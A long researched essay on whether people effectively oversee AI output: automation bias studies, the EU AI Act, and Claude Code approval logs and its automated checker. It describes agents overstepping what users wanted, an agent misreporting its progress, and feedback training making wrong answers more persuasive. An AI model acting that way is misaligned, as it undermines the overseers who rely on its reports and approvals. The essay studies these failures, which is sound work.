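Most of this account comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, including one with The Washington Post in 1999. It is also unclear what would have happened if he had reported a real attack, since other officers would have assessed the warning before the Soviet leadership acted on it. The case shows that someone can reject an official warning under great pressure. Petrov's understanding of how the system worked and what an attack would look like seems to have helped him at least as much as courage.

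### Why cases can't give rates

These cases are famous because of how they ended. An officer who used Petrov's reasoning to dismiss a real attack would be a standard example of overconfidence. Such cases can't show how often operators keep quiet, or how often they are right when they object.

An insurer can't tell whether reviewers should act on their doubts by investigating only the decisions that ended in disaster. Suppose it investigates 20 disastrous claim decisions and finds that its reviewers had private doubts about 12 of them. If they also had doubts about 3,000 sound decisions that nobody investigated, only one doubt in 251 was right. Acting on the doubts might still be worthwhile if errors are costly enough.

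Witnesses may also be wrong about what they knew. Aviation Today (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in a simulator study shut down an engine because of a false fire message, although they later said that such a message alone was not reason enough. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" supporting signs that had not been there, so an accident inquiry that relied on their memories would have concluded that they had checked.

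### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

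These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them, effective July 27, 2026. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but does not mention claim decisions, so the insurance reviewer's work may fall outside it.

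Skitka's comparison of instructions is a rough test of whether knowing about automation bias helps. It suggests that overseers who know about the bias will follow bad advice somewhat less often, but will not get better at noticing what the system fails to report.

Htin mainly objects that such laws require a person to be present without making sure the person can do the job. The overseer then becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox similarly argues that a law can guarantee the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when to intervene. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds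 that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

A reasonable reply is that Article 26 of the Act requires the organization using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A company that gave someone 400 decisions a day and no power to reject any would have trouble showing that it had complied. Htin also proposes strengthening oversight duties. A company would be negligent if it didn't design a workable role for its overseers or train them on failures. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognized standard. Both rules would move liability toward those who can change the system.

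However, the reply is incomplete. The Act protects people who report violations of it, but an ordinary rejection of an AI's claim decision is not such a report, so a reviewer with full authority to overrule the AI can still get a poor appraisal for using that authority too often.

### Making it easier to object

Employers should first find out whether silence is the problem. Suppose an insurer plants 40 errors among the decisions a reviewer checks, and asks the reviewer for a private confidence rating on each decision. If the reviewer rates 34 of the planted errors as probably wrong but sends back only 24, ten got through because the reviewer kept quiet. The reviewer missed the other six through inattention or lack of skill, so making it safer to object would not help catch them.

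If people are keeping quiet, a sensible start is to give them the authority to stop the system without being punished for it. At Toyota's factories, any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord that summons a team leader, and the line stops if the two can't fix it in time. Pulling the cord takes little effort, and the worker doesn't have to prove anything. The insurer could let reviewers put a decision on hold with one click, leaving someone else to investigate. This works for claims because a short delay does little harm. It would have helped the Patriot crew less, because waiting could have been fatal for them.

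Reviewers also need protection when they object and turn out to be wrong. When errors are rare, even a good reviewer's objections are mostly false alarms, so a manager who judged objections only by their outcome would fault most of them. It is fairer to judge an objection by whether the file gave a sensible reason for doubt. The company should still tell reviewers how their objections turned out, and it can use planted errors to identify anyone who rejects decisions indiscriminately.

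A second reviewer is more useful if the two work separately and record their verdicts before they confer. If each misses 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. But if 10% of errors are of a kind that neither can recognize, 11% get past both, even if each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 20%. A second reviewer with different training might therefore add more than one with the same background. If either reviewer can reject a decision and each wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, the pair may reject up to 20% of them, so the company would need someone to settle disagreements.

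Some organizations name a dissenter, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. This removes much of the social risk, since nobody can blame the dissenter for disagreeing. But people may discount objections they know are part of the job. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. A dissenter also can't argue about 400 claims a day, so the role suits larger decisions, such as whether to let a new version of the AI handle a type of claim.

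Jovchevski and colleagues propose giving part of this role to software that prompts operators to reflect on a recommendation or presents reasons to doubt it. The "Verify" label failed in Skitka's experiment, which suggests that such prompts would have to be specific. A note that the claimant's policy changed last month gives the reviewer a fact to check, and a reason to write on the form if they object.

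## Experiments in which people check AI output

The aids in the simulator experiments gave short diagnoses that people could compare with a gauge. Current AI systems write fluent paragraphs, give reasons and cite sources, so a wrong answer can look as well supported as a right one. In several experiments run in 2025 and 2026, researchers knew which AI outputs were wrong and recorded who noticed.

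Two earlier studies had suggested that this would be hard. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for classifying mammograms, supposedly from an AI, and made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. According to figures in the review by Sánchez, the least experienced classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

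In 2024 Wen and colleagues studied training on human feedback, which rewards a language model for answers that people approve of. The training made a model no better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs. But after the training, the share of its wrong answers that people accepted when given a few minutes to check them rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

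### Doctors with faulty advice

In a trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors received six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors who received the unaltered advice.

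That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, accuracy on those fell by about 29 points, to around 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals for the finding that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below what people managed alone. It also cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when the advice is harder to verify.

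Doctors can also defer too little to AI. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

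In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could use it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on about half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 80% of its wrong answers. They were also more confident than people without it (77% versus 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates the harm because many people would have reached the same wrong answer without the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot did harm only when people opened the chat, their accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. The experiment didn't record how hard people thought, so some may have considered the chatbot's answer carefully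 and still found it convincing.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. A 30-second limit lowered accuracy, but people followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%).

### Saying "I don't know"

An operator who isn't sure about an output can withhold approval, as an insurance reviewer does by putting a claim on hold. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), access to AI made people much less willing to withhold an answer. Over five experiments, 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

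In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for its advice declined 3%. Results were similar whether people requested the advice or saw it automatically. In the experiment that measured confidence, AI advice raised people's confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. In some conditions, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only when they were at least 50% sure. People with AI advice answered almost everything and were right 17% of the time, so they lost money. But their average confidence was about 74, so answering seemed like a good bet to them. When the researchers repeated the terms before every question, people with AI advice declined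 8% of the questions instead of 2%.

These people had some excuse, because several better-known models got many of the same questions right, and someone with no record of an AI's performance might reasonably expect it to know about films. An operator who knows that a system often fails on a certain kind of question might decline more often.

The way AI writes may be part of the trouble. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI sounds confident and rarely says that a subject is outside its area. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. AI usually writes fluently even when it is wrong, so fluency is a poor guide to accuracy.

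### Code that passes its tests

Software should be easier to check than a diagnosis, because programmers can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent whose work was sometimes faulty. Some faults caused an automatic check to fail, while others were silent, meaning the code passed the checks but was wrong.

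People readily identified faults that made a check fail, but they often missed faults that didn't, and stayed highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, or tests that could not have revealed the fault. Others saw evidence of the fault but misread it, like the students in the Berlin simulator who opened the right readings without taking them in.

As with automated pre-checks, the operator is left with the errors that look fine. The operator may also be less suspicious of output that has passed the tests. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which even experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do.

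*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure programs than people without one, but were more likely to believe their programs were secure.

### Checking an AI agent's work

An AI agent might take dozens of steps to answer one question, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find such errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps with written explanations and screenshots.

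In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at the same time and could correct it as it worked. They got a wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect a website's tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

The mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the cart contained only two. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

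Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries for the second study. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and could still open the full record.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
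| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants did worst on wrong answers when they saw the flowchart, and their comments suggest why. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, or that they would have done the same. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still execute a step badly, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the execution. The list made people compare the answer with what the task required. It also took them longest, which may explain some of its advantage. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty could partly explain the ranking.

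For the third study, the researchers built the list into the full record. Participants could click on a requirement, such as a train ticket for a Friday, to see the relevant text and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The table gives the results, with counts calculated from the percentages and average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

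| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help people catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly only because people accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the original display. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but with so few participants this could be chance.

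The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, people were less sure of their verdict when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have used their confidence ratings to choose which answers to recheck. With the new interface, people were about equally sure in both cases, so the ratings would not have helped. There were only 11 wrong acceptances with each interface, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

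One reason may be that the symbols, which the researchers prepared by hand, followed the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green check mark. A real system that generated the symbols from the agent's account would have the same flaw. If an insurer asked its AI to list the conditions for a valid claim and tick off those that were met, the ticks would be as fallible as the AI's decision on the claim.

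The study may understate how much a better display could help. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which would have narrowed any gap between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday work.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and reason before they can continue. Medicine and aviation used such features long before AI, such as checklists and rules that a doctor must consider an alternative diagnosis. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions for AI advice with 199 people. Depending on the version, people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice together with an explanation. However,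 they rated the most effective designs lowest.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried the idea on longer AI output. They had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and then the draft it produced. Some had to answer short questions about the plan before they could see the draft. Depending on the version, they had to say what the plan assumed, what would change if a key step were different, or both.

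Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Adding what-if questions did not increase the benefit and may have reduced it. Users nevertheless considered the what-if questions more helpful, so an employer who chose prompts by surveying staff might pick the less effective kind.

The insurance reviewer could answer a similar question, such as what the decision assumes about the date of the damage. At 15 seconds for each of 400 decisions, this would add 100 minutes to the day, so the company might ask it only for large or unusual claims. Reviewers might also start to answer without thinking after a few weeks, which a single-session experiment would not reveal.

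People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, which is a good reason to ask them to commit to an answer first. Ghanem argues that once a person has read the machine's verdict, their errors are no longer statistically independent of the machine's. But committing first doesn't fully protect people from being misled. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw a model's response and answered again. When the response was misleading, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. This is only weak evidence against the method, because some of the unchanged answers may have been right to begin with.

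Operators also find it hard to commit to their own answer first when the AI makes suggestions during the work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a voice assistant that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient and forming their first ideas, and reports signs of overreliance. Holding suggestions back until the doctor has noted a likely diagnosis might help, but it would also delay suggestions about what to ask next.

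### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

An explanation can help people check an answer if it exposes a mistake in the reasoning, but it can also make the answer more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of advice from GPT-4 in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who had nearly 14 years of experience on average. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with the advice, and the researchers left GPT-4's errors in place.

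| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the top one | 63–80% for the top one |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. But radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it (last column of the table), which gives little support to that explanation.

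Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses, which is valuable but takes a different skill from catching errors.

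In the study of rare blood diseases, the doctors also got a third attempt after seeing the model's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the harm from misleading responses, but the estimates are extremely imprecise. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 7 to nearly 7,000.

The list of five diagnoses, a way of showing uncertainty, had the worst result. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists usually gave it anyway, despite the four alternatives below it. The AI was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and these were not always the same cases, so differences between the cases could explain part of the gap between formats. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without the AI.

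Marking uncertainty may be more useful if it shows people where to look. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other summaries conveyed unjustified confidence. But Agarwal and colleagues found that people check less when an AI seems confident, so marking the doubtful items could lead people to miss more errors in the other items. A company could measure this effect by planting errors in items that the AI had marked as certain.

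### Warnings, training and rewards

General warnings did little in the simulator experiments, and the Pakistani trial gives no reason to expect a short course to do much more. Its doctors had spent 20 hours learning what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, but faulty advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

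Rewards combined with feedback had a larger effect. In their last experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether their answer was right. The table covers the puzzles on which people opened the chat. Rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, and rejecting right advice as a false alarm.

| | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ | c |
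|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Reward and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

People rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice, so they became better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious.

There are two reasons for caution. First, people given payment and feedback became better at the puzzles but no less vulnerable to bad advice. They solved 64% of the puzzles instead of 42% without AI, and 46% instead of 31% with faulty AI. Faulty AI therefore lowered their scores by about 19 points, compared with 12 for people without payment and feedback. Second, the feedback was immediate and always correct, unlike the feedback the insurance reviewer gets. The film experiments, which changed only the payment, produced smaller gains. People asked for advice less often, and in one experiment the share of correct answers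 among people with AI rose from 11% to 16%.

### A second AI as critic

Another AI can read an output and list its faults, which gives the operator something specific to check. But the critic may miss the same faults as the AI it criticizes, especially if they share a developer or training data.

Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the rate at which the critic misses the first AI's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means that the two systems fail independently. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 claim decisions, and the critic misses 20% of errors planted by staff but 60% of the AI's own. The ratio is 3, and six errors get past the critic, rather than the two that the company might expect from the planted errors. Ghanem cites research in which language models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, a trend that would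 raise the ratio over time.

AI critics can also miss bugs when the task doesn't state the rule that the code breaks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests in which critics looked for a bug in each of five short programs. Some of the programs were wrong only by the conventions of a trade. One, for example, divided an insurance premium over a fixed 365 days instead of the actual number of days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was and which family of models did the reviewing. Five programs are too few for a reliable rate, but the critics plausibly missed bugs because nobody had told them the conventions, and a human reviewer would have the same problem.

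AI critics can examine material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged critiques, some written by AI, of published papers. Several were impressed that an AI reviewer had read a paper's computer code and found a fault in it, and one commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the code.

The operator still has to decide whether the criticism is right. One of these scientists had not read all the code, so couldn't be certain that an AI reviewer was correct, though it seemed to be. Another checked a criticism by Anthropic's Claude with Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on the same family of models. That is an understandable way to save time, but it exposes the final check to the shared blind spot again.

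### Rare errors, long use and hard cases

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a system a company would normally deploy. It was wrong on nearly all the film questions, half of the puzzles, half of the agent's tasks in the third Magentic-UI study, and 20–35% of the radiology cases. Testing how people handle rarer errors would take too long. If the agent had given one wrong answer in 1,000, the 12 participants would each have needed more than 130 hours for the group to encounter 24 errors in total.

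The experiments on rare targets suggest that people would catch a smaller share of errors if errors were rarer. Someone who catches 13 of 24 wrong answers in a test where half the answers are wrong, and who knows it is a test, will probably do worse after a month of correct answers.

Sessions of about an hour also don't show how habits develop. In interviews before Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, one user described checking an AI's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another recalled that a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it". These experiments don't establish how long such a shock lasts, or whether a prompt that works on the first day still works on the sixtieth.

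The experiments also favor errors that somebody can identify, because researchers need to know the right answer to score a verdict. They therefore use puzzles, published cases, short programs and facts on websites. Participants missed many of the errors, though they could in principle have found most of them with enough time. An operator who checks work beyond their own expertise may not be able to find an error however long they look. To measure how far an AI critic can make up for what the operator doesn't know, researchers could have experts plant errors in specialist work and then have people with less knowledge check it, with and without the critic.

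## Usage records and interviews from people who supervise AI agents

Company records are better evidence of how people supervise an AI agent after months of daily use, which hour-long experiments can't show. The most detailed published records concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it.

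For most of its history, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. At that rate, users who reject 3% of commands reject 30 in every 1,000, and at most one of those is dangerous. They must reject most of the others for different reasons, such as considering a command pointless. They also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't accept everything by reflex, though rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants a different approach.

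The logs can't show whether the user thought before approving. A developer may correctly judge a familiar command in half a second, and a one-minute delay may only mean that the developer was doing something else.

### A planted dangerous command

One way around this is to plant a command that people should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

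Real users might do better, since the testers had no files of their own to lose. They might also do worse, since the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, so the decline within sessions could mean that they became less able to recognize danger, more reluctant to object, or both. If the timing of the planted command wasn't random, the testers who saw it late may also have been those who clicked fastest, which could explain some of the decline.

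Anthropic ran its automated checker, itself a Claude model, on the same commands, and the checker blocked 89% of them. The table shows how the two sets of verdicts overlapped. The counts in its first and last cells are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers rejected about 15% of the dangerous commands that the checker blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the commands that the checker missed were probably harder for people to recognize too. Theory predicts this problem with automated pre-checks. Adding a tester to the checker would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

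The checker does worse on subtler cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

Anthropic used these results to justify letting the checker replace most permission requests, which also makes its product more convenient. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. But users chose which mode to work in, and may have kept manual approval for riskier projects.

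### Approval fatigue

People who face many permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Many then turn off the requests altogether. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run nearly any program without asking, and a quarter of sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

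People who approve requests quickly may be tired, as the word "fatigue" suggests, but they may also have learned that nearly every request is safe, or be unable to judge the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

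*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't give enough information (a few reports involved both). Some users had accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of approval requests per session.

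For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. A tool that stops asking after ten approvals could keep doing something the user approved only because they weren't paying attention.

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Salerno and colleagues cite a test in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that people wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. People had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

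### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Meanwhile, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is the work Claude does before it stops or the user steps in.)

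Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work, monitor it actively and step in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasizes that these users grant much more freedom but intervene only slightly more often.

Interruptions may also rise because people who approve everything automatically no longer object by rejecting permission requests. If each turn includes three requests, a user who rejects 3% of requests will reject at least one in about 9% of turns. If they interrupt another 5% of turns, they object in about 14% overall. A user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns therefore interrupts more often but objects less often.

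Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings pushed new users toward manual approval. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed initially from those who quit after 50.

People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. Claude classified the reasons for a large sample of interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone or had changed their minds.

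People can also be right to intervene less when a system improves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. More worryingly, among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude estimated both percentages and tended to overstate human involvement.

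Supervisors who wait for visible trouble may step in too late. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the errors behind 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

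In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information through a company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person could have seen the mistake by checking early, but waiting for an error message would not have revealed it.

Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so they can't say how often successful runs contain similar warning signs. A supervisor who investigated every apparent contradiction might raise many false alarms. The move from approvals to interruptions seems sensible for work that people can easily undo, but the records don't show that it catches more errors. A company could test this by planting faults in sessions with each kind of supervision and comparing how many faults supervisors notice.

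### What developers say they do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 about how they supervise agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, which doesn't fit well with Anthropic's account of active monitoring. But they gave their agents fairly small tasks, so there was less to watch.

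Instead, they put effort into the plan. They discussed the design with the agent, divided the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves. Several then relied on the plan as an accurate account of what the agent would do. "I don't care what it does in between," one said of the agent's work after the plan.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers concentrated on planning so that agents would need less supervision later. But they still kept the plan in view during the work because, in one developer's words, agents were "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Reviewing the plan beforehand can't catch drift that happens during the work.

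Developers also trusted agents more when they knew less about the task. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if the answers were similar, although two agents can make the same mistake.

Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes, which is reasonable when little is at stake. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) is also more reassuring. It combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite such research as showing that experienced developers repeatedly steer and edit an agent's work because they don't trust its first attempt.

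Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all were experienced users. Interviews also depend on what people notice about their own habits. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that found that code reviewers worked differently from how they intended.

Outside programming, companies rely heavily on people to check agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 systems in use or on trial. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, and 74% of them reported depending primarily on human evaluation, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. They could select several methods, and just over half also used an AI model as a judge.

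Many of these agents had little freedom. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. That figure may already be out of date, since Anthropic now advertises agents that work for days. The survey doesn't measure how well the human checks worked. One team's agent helped clinicians get insurance approvals, and the team learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

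That team and one other used a more selective system, in which an AI judge rated its confidence in each output. Experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal errors in outputs the judge was confident about.

### Could careless approvals train the next model?

Mitchell and colleagues propose that poor oversight could reinforce itself. AI companies train models partly on human feedback. If tired people approve fluent, confident-sounding output without checking it, and developers treat those approvals as successes, training could make future output easier to approve but no more accurate. People would then check even less, and the next round of feedback would be worse.

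This is a hypothesis. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing, which supports one part of it. But nobody has demonstrated the whole loop in deployed agents, and Mitchell and colleagues don't show that companies train models on permission clicks.

If a company did train a model on approval clicks, the clicks would be a poor signal. Suppose users approve 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones, the latter being the rate among Anthropic's testers. A model rewarded for every approval would receive, on average, only about 11% less reward for a dangerous command than for a safe one, and a small gain in convenience or persuasiveness could outweigh that difference.

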